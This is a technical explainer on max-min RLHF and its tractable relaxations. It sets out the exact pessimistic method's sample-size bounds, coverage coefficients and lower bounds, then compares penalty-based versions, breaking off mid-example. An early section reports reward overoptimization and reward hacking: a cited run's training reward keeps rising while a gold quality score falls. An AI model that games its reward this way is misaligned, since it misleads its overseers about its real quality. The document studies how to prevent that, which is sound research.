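# Which Pessimism Guarantees Survive Tractable Relaxations of Max-Min RLHF

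## What is max-min RLHF, and why is it relaxed?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a model, most often a large language model, on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. The standard method fits a numerical score, the reward, to those judgements and then trains the model to produce outputs with a high reward. But a finite set of judgements fits many reward functions about equally well, and these can disagree badly about outputs that nobody judged. Max-min RLHF trains the model to do well under the worst reward function that the judgements still allow. (The minimum runs over reward functions, not over groups of people with different tastes.)

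Exact max-min RLHF has strong statistical guarantees, but nobody can run it on a large neural network. People instead run relaxations, which are computable problems that replace the exact one. A relaxation has the same motivation as the exact method but may not keep its guarantees.

### From preferences to a reward

The data are N preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. In control problems, the two items are trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions. The setting is offline, meaning nobody collects more labels during training. A policy π assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt, so a language model is a policy.

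Most of the theory assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is the sigmoid of their reward difference:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here r* is the true reward, which nobody observes. Equal rewards give a coin flip, an advantage of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning, and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. Maximum-likelihood fitting picks, from a class 𝓡 of candidate functions, the one that makes the observed labels most probable. With y⁺ for the winner and y⁻ for the loser of each pair,

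$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \ell(r),\qquad \ell(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

When the reward is linear in some features of the response, fitting it to preference data is logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The likelihood depends only on reward differences, so raising the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount does not change the fit. Preference data therefore carry no information about how good a response is in itself.

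The theorems also need bounded rewards, say between 0 and R. When one response is far better than the other, the label is almost certain and so gives little information about the size of the difference. Guarantees under the Bradley-Terry model therefore include a factor exponential in R. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) regard this factor as intrinsic to the model.

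### Overoptimization

Standard RLHF next looks for the policy with the highest expected fitted reward, minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. What one actually wants is a high true value,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big].$$

With enough optimization, the training reward and true quality diverge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measured this in a reinforcement-learning run on medical questions, using a separate "gold" score to stand in for true quality. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then began to fall, while the training reward kept rising to 72%. The reward in that run came from written grading rubrics, not a model trained on preferences, so the result is evidence only for the general pattern. The pattern was seen earlier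 with preference-trained rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces it to classical RLHF pipelines and also finds it in methods without an explicit reward model, sometimes before the first pass over the data is complete.

This differs from ordinary overfitting because a reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still score the optimized policy's responses inaccurately. The held-out comparisons come from the same distribution as the training data, but the policy moves away from that distribution as it is optimized. Among responses the data do not cover, optimization then favors those whose reward the model overestimates.

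### Three responses

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses an example small enough to solve by hand. The example has no prompt and only three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. The data compare a with b and never include c.

For example, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a won 249 of 400 comparisons with b, which is what the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward difference of 0.5. Maximum likelihood then fixes r(a) − r(b) at 0.5 but does not constrain r(c), which does not appear in the likelihood. The true rewards for a, b and c, (1, 0.5, 0), therefore fit the data exactly as well as (0.8, 0.3, 1), and both are best fits. A policy that maximizes the second set of rewards always answers c and gets a true reward of 0, while answering a would give 1.

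The KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. The optimal KL-regularized policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and renormalizes. Suppose the reference policy gives answers a, b and c probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and β is 0.05. With the fitted rewards (0.8, 0.3, 1), the resulting policy gives c a probability above 0.9. A larger β would reduce the shift toward c, but it would also reduce the desirable shift from b to a.

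Skipping the reward model, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does, doesn't help either. DPO trains the policy on the preference data, using β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. Suppose the data contain a single comparison, in which a beat b, and the reference policy gives a and b equal probability. The DPO loss is then log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β). Any policy with π(b) = 0 and π(a) > 0 minimizes it, including one that answers c half the time. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures of both RLHF and DPO to treating the fitted reward as if it were exact.

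### The worst allowed reward

Offline reinforcement learning has a standard remedy, pessimism, which means judging each policy by the least favourable account of the world that the data support. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to preferences, and theirs is the exact max-min method. It begins with a reward confidence set, which contains all reward functions in the class whose log-likelihood is within a fixed slack ζ of the best fit:

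$$\mathcal R(\mathcal D)=\big\{\,r\in\mathcal R:\ \ell(r)\ \ge\ \ell(\hat r)-\zeta\,\big\}.$$

The slack ζ is the confidence radius. It must be large enough for the set to contain the true reward with high probability, and that is possible only if the true reward lies in 𝓡 to begin with, an assumption that goes by the name of realizability. The method then selects the policy whose lowest value over the set, relative to a baseline policy, is highest:

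$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R(\mathcal D)}\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]\Big).$$

The subtraction is needed because the data contain information only about differences between rewards. Without it, the minimization could lower all rewards by the same amount, which the data cannot rule out. A natural baseline is the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons.

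If the baseline in the example answers a and b equally often and the confidence radius is 2, the set contains every reward function with r(a) − r(b) between roughly 0.3 and 0.7 and r(c) anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Policy | A worst allowed reward for (a, b, c) | Worst value relative to baseline | True value relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| always a | (1, 0.7, 0) | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| always b | (1, 0.3, 0) | −0.35 | −0.25 |
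| always c | (1, 0.7, 0) | −0.85 | −0.75 |

The max-min policy always answers a, because any mixture of responses has a lower worst case. This calculation doesn't depend on c being bad, so the result would be the same if c were as good as a or better. The drawback of pessimism is that it doesn't find good responses that are absent from the data.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a short argument for why this works, for the case of choosing one of several slot-machine arms, and it carries over. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy relative to the baseline, and L(π) its lowest value over the confidence set. If the set contains the true reward, then V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂). Since π̂ maximizes L, also L(π̂) ≥ L(π) for any other policy π. Hence

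$$\underbrace{J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{suboptimality gap}}=V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\ \le\ V(\pi)-L(\pi).$$

The suboptimality gap is the true expected reward of any comparator policy π minus that of the learned policy. The right-hand side is the comparator's true expected reward minus its worst-case expected reward, so it does not depend on the learned policy. In the example, if the comparator always answers a, the bound is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 and the actual gap is zero.

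### Coverage

How far the worst case can understate a comparator depends on how well the data cover it. The coverage coefficient C measures how much a reward error on the data can grow when carried over to that comparator. Write Δ_r for the reward difference r(x,y) − r(x,y′). Then

$$C(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(y,y')\sim\text{data}}\big[(\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_r)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

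If C is 10, a typical error of 0.01 on the data can become an error of 0.1 in the comparator's value. Huang and colleagues use a cruder measure that depends only on probabilities. They take the ratio of the comparator's probability to that of the policy that generated the data, and average it over the comparator's own responses. This density ratio is on a squared scale, so it appears under a square root where C appears outside one. If the data in the example draw a and b with probability 1/2 each, the ratio is 2 for a policy that always answers a and infinite for one that always answers c.

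A method has single-policy concentrability if its guarantee depends on the coverage of the comparator alone. Under all-policy concentrability the guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even when the comparator is well covered. With ε_N for the reward error on the data, which shrinks as N grows, and leaving out constants, the two are

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim C(\pi)\,\varepsilon_N\qquad\text{against}\qquad J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim \max_{\pi'}C(\pi')\,\varepsilon_N.$$

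*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this contrast for learning from numerical rewards. Let γ bound the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward, up to a shift for each prompt. The greedy policy, which maximizes the fitted reward, has a gap of at most 2γ√(K − 1), where K is the density ratio for the worst-covered response that some candidate reward ranks first. A pessimistic policy has the same bound with K replaced by the density ratio for the optimal policy. In the three-response example, the pessimistic bound is 2γ and the greedy bound is infinite. This is why Barla and colleagues treat single-policy concentrability as the theoretical certificate of robustness to overoptimization.

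### Why the exact problem gives way to relaxations

With three responses, the inner minimization takes a few subtractions, but with a neural reward model it is a search over millions or billions of weights, under a constraint on the likelihood of the entire dataset. This search must be repeated for every policy the outer search visits. Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general, and Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call it intractable for general function classes.

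The replacements give up different parts of the problem. Liu and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty, so the inner problem minimizes the data loss plus η times the policy's relative value. A larger η means more pessimism. Under further assumptions, they reduce this to a single training loss, the sum of the DPO loss and a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which is the negative log-probability of given responses. Kang and Oh keep an adversary and alternate between training the policy and the reward model. Huang and colleagues replace the adversary with a closed-form regularizer that penalizes departures from the reference policy more heavily than KL does. Barla and colleagues train a small ensemble of policies on separate parts of the data and take the minimum over its members.

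Six properties decide how much of the exact guarantee such a replacement retains:

- The rate at which the gap shrinks with N. At 1/√N, halving the gap takes four times the data; at N^(−1/4) it takes sixteen times.
- The dependence on coverage: whether the comparator's own C governs the bound, and to what power.
- Validity for every comparator at once. A coefficient tuned to one comparator can give a sharp bound against that policy and a looser one against the rest.
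- Being no worse than the baseline, whatever the data happen to cover.
- Tolerance of imperfect optimization. The theorems usually concern exact maxima and minima, and neural-network training delivers neither.
- Known constants. A confidence radius or penalty weight is of little use if its correct value depends on quantities that nobody can measure. Lee and colleagues raise this about their own pessimistic rule, which needs the error level γ and the coverage of every candidate policy as inputs; a safe worst-case value for γ exists, but it can be too crude to help.

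## What does the exact method guarantee?

Zhan and colleagues call their exact max-min method FREEHAND. It fits a reward r̂ by maximum likelihood, forms the reward confidence set around r̂, and returns the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set, relative to the baseline.

The reward may depend on a whole trajectory in any way and need not be a sum of rewards for single steps. That suits language models, where a trajectory is a complete response and people judge the response as a whole. FREEHAND also needs to know how each action changes the state, which is trivial for text because each new token simply joins the text before it. (A variant for unknown dynamics has a second confidence set and a second error term.)

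### The bound

Their Theorem 1 requires ζ to be a constant times log(𝒩/δ), where 𝒩 measures the size of the reward class and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every comparator policy π satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ c\;\,C(\pi)\;\kappa\;\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}},$$

where c is a universal constant.

Here C(π) is the comparator's coverage coefficient, and 𝒩 is the number of functions needed to approximate the predictions of every reward in 𝓡 to within 1/N. If 𝓡 is finite, 𝒩 is at most the number of reward functions in it. For rewards linear in d features, log 𝒩 grows roughly like d log N.

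The factor κ arises because labels carry information about win probabilities, and the theorem needs reward differences. It is the inverse of the smallest slope of the link function, which is the function that turns a reward difference into a win probability. For the sigmoid the slope is smallest at the ends of the range, so

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\min_{|z|\le R}\sigma'(z)}=2+e^{R}+e^{-R}.$$

A reward advantage of 4 gives a win probability of 98.2% and an advantage of 5 gives 99.3%, so an error of about one percentage point in the probability can correspond to an error of one unit in the reward. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) has the same expression for linear rewards, with R replaced by twice the product of the bounds on the features and the weights.

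### Why it holds

When 𝓡 is finite, the proof is short and gives explicit constants. Let ζ = log(2|𝓡|/δ), where |𝓡| is the number of reward functions.

The confidence set contains the true reward r* with probability at least 1 − δ/2. For any fixed r in 𝓡, the ratio of the observed labels' probability under r to their probability under r* has expectation 1, because the probabilities of the two possible labels for each pair sum to 1. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds 2|𝓡|/δ with probability at most δ/(2|𝓡|). A union bound over 𝓡 then shows that some function beats r* by more than ζ in log-likelihood with probability at most δ/2. Otherwise, r̂ beats r* by at most ζ, which is the condition for r* to be in the set.

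Every reward in the set also predicts the labels almost as well as r* does. Zhan and colleagues take this step from earlier work, but for a finite class one can repeat the argument above with the square root of the likelihood ratio. The expectation of that square root is at most exp(−N h²), where h² is the average squared Hellinger distance (a standard distance between probability distributions) between the label probabilities under r and under r*. So the further r's predictions are from the truth, the less likely r is to fit the data well. Markov's inequality and a sum over the class now give, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

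$$N h^2\ \le\ \zeta+\tfrac12\big(\ell(r^*)-\ell(r)\big)\qquad\text{for every } r\in\mathcal R.$$

A function in the set trails r* by at most ζ, so its h² is at most 3ζ/(2N). The squared difference between two win probabilities is at most twice the squared Hellinger distance. Writing p_r for the win probability under r,

$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(p_r-p_{r^*})^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{3\zeta}{N}.$$

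The slope of the sigmoid is at least 1/κ over the allowed range, so an error of e in the win probability means an error of at most κe in the reward difference. Every reward in the set therefore has a root-mean-square error of at most κ√(3ζ/N) on the reward differences in the data.

It remains to carry this accuracy over to the comparator. When the set contains r*, the suboptimality gap is at most the comparator's true relative value minus its worst-case relative value, as shown earlier. Let r_π be the reward in the set that is worst for π. Then

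$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_{r_\pi}\big]\ \le\ C(\pi)\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_{r_\pi})^2\big]}\ \le\ C(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{3\zeta}{N}}.$$

The middle inequality follows from the definition of C. If a method maximized r̂ instead, its bound would have an extra term for how much r̂ overestimates the policy the method chooses, and the data would have to cover that policy too.

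For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues group the reward functions into 𝒩 brackets, each with an upper envelope on the predicted probabilities. An envelope's probabilities for each pair can sum to more than 1, but by at most 1/N. Over the N pairs in the dataset, this excess multiplies the expected likelihood ratio by at most (1 + 1/N)^N, which is below e.

### A linear example in numbers

Suppose annotators care about two yes-or-no features of an answer, whether it is correct and whether it is polite. Each feature has a weight, and an answer's reward is the sum of the weights of the features it has. Both weights are nonnegative multiples of R/100, and their sum is at most R, which leaves 5,151 possible reward functions. The true weights are both positive.

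Exactly one answer in each pair is correct. The answers differ in politeness in only one pair in a hundred, and in those pairs the correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to be the polite one. The baseline is correct half the time and polite half the time.

A comparator that is always correct, and polite half the time, has C = 0.5. One that is always correct and always polite has C of about 5, because the data contain so little information about politeness. With δ = 0.05, the explicit bound guarantees a gap of at most a tenth of the reward range once N reaches these values:

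| R | κ | N, against "always correct" | N, against "always correct and polite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 24,000 | 2.4 million |
| 3 | 22 | 50,000 | 5.0 million |
| 5 | 150 | 830,000 | 84 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 4.5 billion | 450 billion |

The last column is about a hundred times the one before it because C is ten times larger and the required N grows with C². N also increases down the table because κ increases and N grows with κ².

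These sample sizes are sufficient for every problem with the same C, κ and class size, but an easy problem needs far fewer. With R = 10, about twenty labels that all favour the correct answer exclude every reward function that gives correctness no weight, so the max-min policy always answers correctly. Those labels are enough to show which answer is better, and most of the billions of samples in the table are needed to estimate how much better it is.

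The exponential factor may be avoidable, since the lower bounds described below do not contain it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, call it fundamental to the Bradley-Terry model, as Huang and colleagues do, but they support this by citing its repeated appearance in published upper bounds.

In control problems the factor can be worse, because the range of a reward summed over many steps grows with their number. Zhan and colleagues avoid this in a variant where annotators compare single actions, so κ depends on how much one action can matter, which is often much less than R. But the variant needs a different kind of label and assumes that the best action usually beats the others by a clear margin.

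### What the bound implies

The radius ζ depends on the reward class and δ but not on any comparator. The proof also uses one favourable event for all comparators together. The theorem is therefore a lower bound on the learned policy's value that automatically uses whichever comparator makes it strongest:

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi}\Big\{J(\pi)-C(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{3\zeta/N}\Big\}.$$

In the example, let R = 1, let the true weights be 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for politeness, and let N be a million. The always-correct policy is worth 0.95 and the bound against it is 0.015, so the learned policy is worth at least 0.935. The policy that is also always polite is worth 1, but the bound against it is 0.155, so it guarantees only 0.845. The slightly worse comparator therefore gives the stronger guarantee. Jiang and Xie make the same point about offline reinforcement learning in general, where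 a pessimistic guarantee can be useful even if the data do not cover the optimal policy.

The exact method works without knowing the coverage coefficient C, because minimizing over the confidence set penalizes poor coverage without computing C. Jiang and Xie describe a more direct form of pessimism, which estimates each policy's value and subtracts that policy's own error bound. It has the same kind of guarantee, but it requires knowing the coverage of every candidate policy, which is usually unknown when the dynamics are unknown. In FREEHAND, C could not be an input anyway, since its definition contains the true reward.

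The coefficient C(π) is also often smaller than a bound based on probability ratios. Let K_traj be the largest ratio, over all trajectories, of a trajectory's probability under the comparator to its probability in the data. If the baseline is the distribution that produced one side of the pairs, and K_traj is computed using the distribution that produced the other side, then C(π) ≤ √K_traj. C can reach this bound when the class contains every possible reward function.

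Restricting the reward class can give a much stronger guarantee. In the example, if an always-correct policy phrased its answers in ways that never occur in the data, K_traj would be infinite, but C would still be 0.5 because only the two features matter. The theorem requires the class to contain the true reward, so it would not apply if annotators also cared about phrasing.

### No worse than the baseline

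If the comparator is the baseline itself, the numerator in the definition of C is zero for every reward function. So C is zero, and the theorem reduces to

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_{\text{base}})\qquad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

The guarantee has no error term and does not depend on N, κ or the quality of the data. The baseline's value relative to itself is zero under every reward, so its worst case is zero. The max-min policy's worst case is at least as high. Because the set contains r*, the policy's true relative value is at least its worst case, and therefore at least zero. This argument requires little beyond the search including the baseline policy and the set containing the true reward.

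Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution of responses on one side of the comparisons as the baseline, because the learned policy is then at least as good as the policy that produced those responses. In practice, people have only samples from that distribution. Replacing the baseline's expected reward with a sample average adds a term of order √(log(1/δ)/N) to the bound, so the learned policy could be worse than the baseline by about that much.

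The guarantee is modest, because any method that returns the baseline unchanged satisfies it. It still matters, because a policy trained against a fitted reward has no such guarantee, as the three-response example showed.

### The linear case

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had earlier proved a bound for linear rewards. Their confidence set is an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ̂. Write φ_π for the average features of a policy's responses, Σ for the average outer product of the feature differences in the data, and ρ for the size of the ellipsoid. The worst case then has a closed form:

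$$(\phi_\pi-\phi_{\text{base}})^{\top}\hat\theta\;-\;\rho\,\sqrt{(\phi_\pi-\phi_{\text{base}})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi_\pi-\phi_{\text{base}})}.$$

The square root is the linear version of the coverage coefficient, and the formula subtracts it explicitly. For the correct and polite comparator, it equals √(0.25/1 + 0.25/0.01), or about 5. Zhan and colleagues show that their coefficient never exceeds this one when the average over the data replaces its expectation. Theorem 1 therefore recovers the linear sample size up to logarithmic factors.

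Subtracting φ_base can determine whether the bound is finite. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The shared first coordinate cancels in every comparison, so the data contain no information about its weight. The coverage term can be arbitrarily large without the subtraction, but it is at most 1 when φ_base is set to the second action's features.

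Pessimism is also provably necessary here. In one problem with four actions, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward has an expected gap of at least 0.1 for every N above 1, while the pessimistic policy's gap shrinks at the rate 1/√N. Across linear problems with coverage coefficient at most C, no method can guarantee a gap below the order of C√(d/N), so neither the linear dependence on C nor the 1/√N rate can be improved.

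### How much coverage is unavoidable

Zhan and colleagues prove two lower bounds of their own for trajectories. One of them, Theorem 3, concerns problems where K_traj is at most some K > 1. For every learning method there is such a problem on which the expected gap is at least of order

$$\min\Big\{K-1,\ \sqrt{(K-1)/N}\Big\}.$$

For K of 2 or more, the hard case has two trajectories in the data, and the one that may be better appears with probability 1/K. Its reward is slightly higher or lower than the other's. Only about 2N/K of the comparisons are between the two, so no method can reliably detect a reward difference much smaller than √(K/N). Since C is at most √K_traj, the upper bound in Theorem 1 nearly matches this limit when N is large.

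Theorem 2 shows that a weaker notion of coverage is not enough. Offline reinforcement learning often needs the data to cover only the states and actions that the comparator visits at each step, not its whole trajectories. The difference can be exponential. If each of 20 independent choices is twice as likely under the comparator as in the data, the probability ratio is 2 at every step but about a million for the whole trajectory.

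Step-by-step coverage is not enough for preferences over trajectories. Suppose only the last two actions matter, each can be a or b, and the data contain only the sequences ab and ba, equally often. One possible reward gives 1 for each a and 0 for each b, and the other reverses these values.

Both sequences in the data have a total reward of 1 in both cases, so every label is a coin flip and more labels can't help distinguish the cases. The best policy is aa in one case and bb in the other, so any method has a gap of at least 1, out of a possible 2, in one of them. The per-step ratio is only 2, because each action appears half the time at each step.

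Jia and colleagues show that this construction depends on how the data was collected. The last action in each sequence is always the opposite of the one before, so the policy that collected the data must have depended on its previous action. A memoryless policy with the same action frequencies at each step would also produce aa and bb, each a quarter of the time, and comparisons involving those sequences would soon identify the reward.

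They prove that when a memoryless policy collected the data and rewards add up over steps, per-step coverage suffices up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. This is because earlier and later steps are independent given the current state. Reward errors in the two parts therefore cannot keep cancelling, and a large error in either part shows up in the totals. But the policy bound they derive from this for preference data also requires coverage of the learned policy, because it uses the fitted reward without pessimism.

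This result does not help with language models, because in the usual token-by-token description the state is the entire text so far. Covering the last state and action therefore means covering the complete response, as Jia and colleagues point out. The relevant coverage is still that of whole responses, except where a restricted reward class makes C smaller.

### What the theorem assumes

The proofs of the gap bound and the comparison with the baseline both require the confidence set to contain r*. It might not contain r* if 𝓡 excludes the true reward, if people's choices don't follow the assumed link function, or if ζ is too small. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues leave the constant in ζ unspecified. The analysis also assumes bounded rewards, since κ is infinite without a bound.

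The remaining assumption is that the max-min problem is solved exactly. The proof relies on the learned policy π̂ having the highest worst-case value of any policy to remove π̂ from the bound. This requires an exact inner minimum for each policy and an exact outer maximum. The theorem has no term for optimization error.

Because the third step is so hard to compute, Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical substitute that drops the constraint and solves

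$$\max_\pi\,\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\tfrac1\eta\,\ell(r)\Big),$$

where η is the penalty weight. One alternates gradient steps, raising the objective in the policy and lowering it in the reward. Each reward step needs only a response from the current policy, a response from the baseline and one labelled pair, so it is feasible for neural networks.

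They call this a Lagrangian formulation but prove no sample-size bound for it. In a true Lagrangian, the multiplier is a variable that adjusts until the constraint holds, whereas here η is fixed. Jiang and Xie discuss the same substitution in offline reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. They say that an algorithm with a fixed weight is inspired by the constrained one but behaves differently statistically and needs its own analysis.

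## What changes when the confidence set becomes a penalty?

Liu and colleagues supplied the sample-size bound that the version with a fixed penalty weight lacked. Their objective is

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)-\tfrac1N\,\ell(r)\Big\}.$$

The last term is the average log loss on the data. The inner minimization can now choose any reward function in the class, but a function that fits the data badly has a high loss, so it is the minimizer only if it also lowers the policy's value a great deal. With a larger η, a given drop in value outweighs a larger misfit, which makes the method more pessimistic. (Zhan and colleagues multiply the total log-likelihood by a single weight. The previous section wrote that weight as 1/η, and it corresponds to 1/(ηN) here.)

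Theorem 5.3 of Liu and colleagues makes the usual assumptions: the true reward lies in 𝓡, rewards lie between 0 and R, and both optimizations are exact. It sets

$$\eta=\frac{1}{(1+e^{R})^2}\sqrt{\frac{24\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}},\qquad \beta=\frac1{\sqrt N},$$

where 𝒩 is now the number of reward functions needed to come within 1/(6(1+e^R)N) of every function in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ,

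$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt6}{4}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,\big(C(\pi)^2+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}\;+\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt N}.$$

The rate is still 1/√N, and the comparator is still the only policy whose coverage affects the bound. The bound holds against every policy at once, because neither η nor β depends on the comparator and the proof uses the same favourable event for all comparators. But C now appears squared, the factor in R is much larger than κ, and the KL term is new.

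### Where the square comes from

For a finite class, the proof of the exact bound needs only small changes. Write V_r(π) for the policy's value relative to the baseline under reward r, and V(π) for the same quantity under r*. The inner minimum for the learned policy is at most the value of the objective at r*. It is also at least the inner minimum for any comparator, because the learned policy maximizes it. Combining the two facts gives

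$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{V(\pi)-V_r(\pi)-\frac{\ell(r^*)-\ell(r)}{\eta N}\Big\}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The learned policy has dropped out of the right-hand side, as it did for the exact method. Let e be the root-mean-square error of r on the reward differences in the data. By the definition of coverage, V(π) − V_r(π) is at most C·e. The likelihood argument from the exact proof shows that a reward function with error e must also fit worse than r*, apart from a chance term. With Λ = log(|𝓡|/δ), and with probability at least 1 − δ,

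$$\frac{\ell(r^*)-\ell(r)}{N}\ \ge\ \frac{e^2}{\kappa^2}-\frac{2\Lambda}{N}\qquad\text{for every } r\in\mathcal R.$$

So the reduction in the comparator's value grows at most linearly in e, while the loss grows quadratically. The difference Ce − e²/(ηκ²) is largest at e = ηκ²C/2, and substituting that value gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\eta\,\kappa^2C(\pi)^2}{4}+\frac{2\Lambda}{\eta N}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

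The first term is the error from too much pessimism and increases with η. The second is the error from too little pessimism and decreases with η, because some wrong reward functions fit the sample slightly better than r* by chance.

The published proof has 1/8 where this one has 1/4. It assumes that the squared Hellinger distance is at least the squared difference in win probabilities, which is off by a factor of two under the paper's definition. For example, for coins that land heads with probability 50% and 60%, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.005 and the squared difference is 0.01. Correcting this doubles the C² term but doesn't change the form of the theorem.

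### One weight for all comparators

Leave the KL term aside for now. If someone knew the comparator's C, the best weight would be √(8Λ/N)/(κC), and the bound would be κC√(2Λ/N). That has the first power of C, like the exact method. In practice one has to guess. If the weight is right for a coverage coefficient of C₀, the bound against a comparator with coefficient C is

$$\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{2N}}\,\Big(\frac{C^2}{C_0}+C_0\Big).$$

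Choosing η without knowing C means setting C₀ = 1, which gives the C² + 1 in the theorem. The table shows the bounds for N = 10,000 as multiples of κ√Λ. The last row is the explicit bound for the exact method, ignoring a log 2 in its radius.

| Method | Bound for C = 2 | Bound for C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, η chosen without knowing C | 0.035 | 0.71 |
| Penalty, η tuned to C = 2 | 0.028 | 0.37 |
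| Penalty, η tuned to C = 10 | 0.074 | 0.14 |
| Exact max-min | 0.035 | 0.17 |

With a single radius, the exact method's bound is within about a quarter of the tuned penalty's in both columns, which no single η achieves. Tuning η to the poorly covered comparator more than doubles the bound against the well-covered one, and tuning it to the well-covered one loosens the bound against the poorly covered one. The difference is larger in the number of pairs required. To keep the same bound when C rises from 2 to 10, the exact method needs 25 times as many pairs, while the penalty with C₀ = 1 needs about 400 times as many.

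(These are ratios between guarantees, not predictions. In the two-feature example with R = 1, κ√Λ is about 17, so at 10,000 pairs every entry for C = 10 exceeds the whole reward range.)

The square matters less when some good policy is well covered. In that example with a million pairs, the exact method's bound was 0.015 against the always-correct policy and 0.155 against the policy that is also always polite. With the penalty at C₀ = 1, the first bound is still 0.015 and the second rises to 0.32. The learned policy's guaranteed value remains 0.935 because it comes from the comparison with the always-correct policy in both cases.

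A penalty is also less sensitive to tuning errors than a radius. If η is off by a factor of two for a given comparator, the bound rises by only 25%. A confidence radius that is too small can exclude the true reward, in which case the exact theorem gives no guarantee.

### Is the square real or an artefact of the proof?

Under the constraint, every allowed reward function has an error of at most κ√(3ζ/N) on the data, whichever policy the outer search is considering. Under the penalty, the error that maximizes the bound is ηκ²C/2, which is larger for a poorly covered policy. The error in that policy's value is C times this, or ηκ²C²/2.

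With linear rewards, the two kinds of pessimism have different formulas. Near its minimum the log loss is roughly quadratic. Write H for its matrix of second derivatives, θ̂ for the fitted weights and φ for the policy's average features minus the baseline's. The penalized worst case is then approximately

$$\phi^{\top}\hat\theta-\frac{\eta}{2}\,\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\phi.$$

The exact method subtracts a multiple of the square root of a quadratic form, so moving twice as far from the baseline in an uncertain direction doubles the amount subtracted. The same move quadruples the penalty, which does not take the square root.

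This changes which policy the method returns. We use the two-feature example again, with R = 1 and true weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for politeness, but now the possible politeness weights can also be negative, so politeness might be harmful. There are now 10,201 possible reward functions. To isolate the effect of pessimism, we assume the fitted weights equal the true ones and set β to zero.

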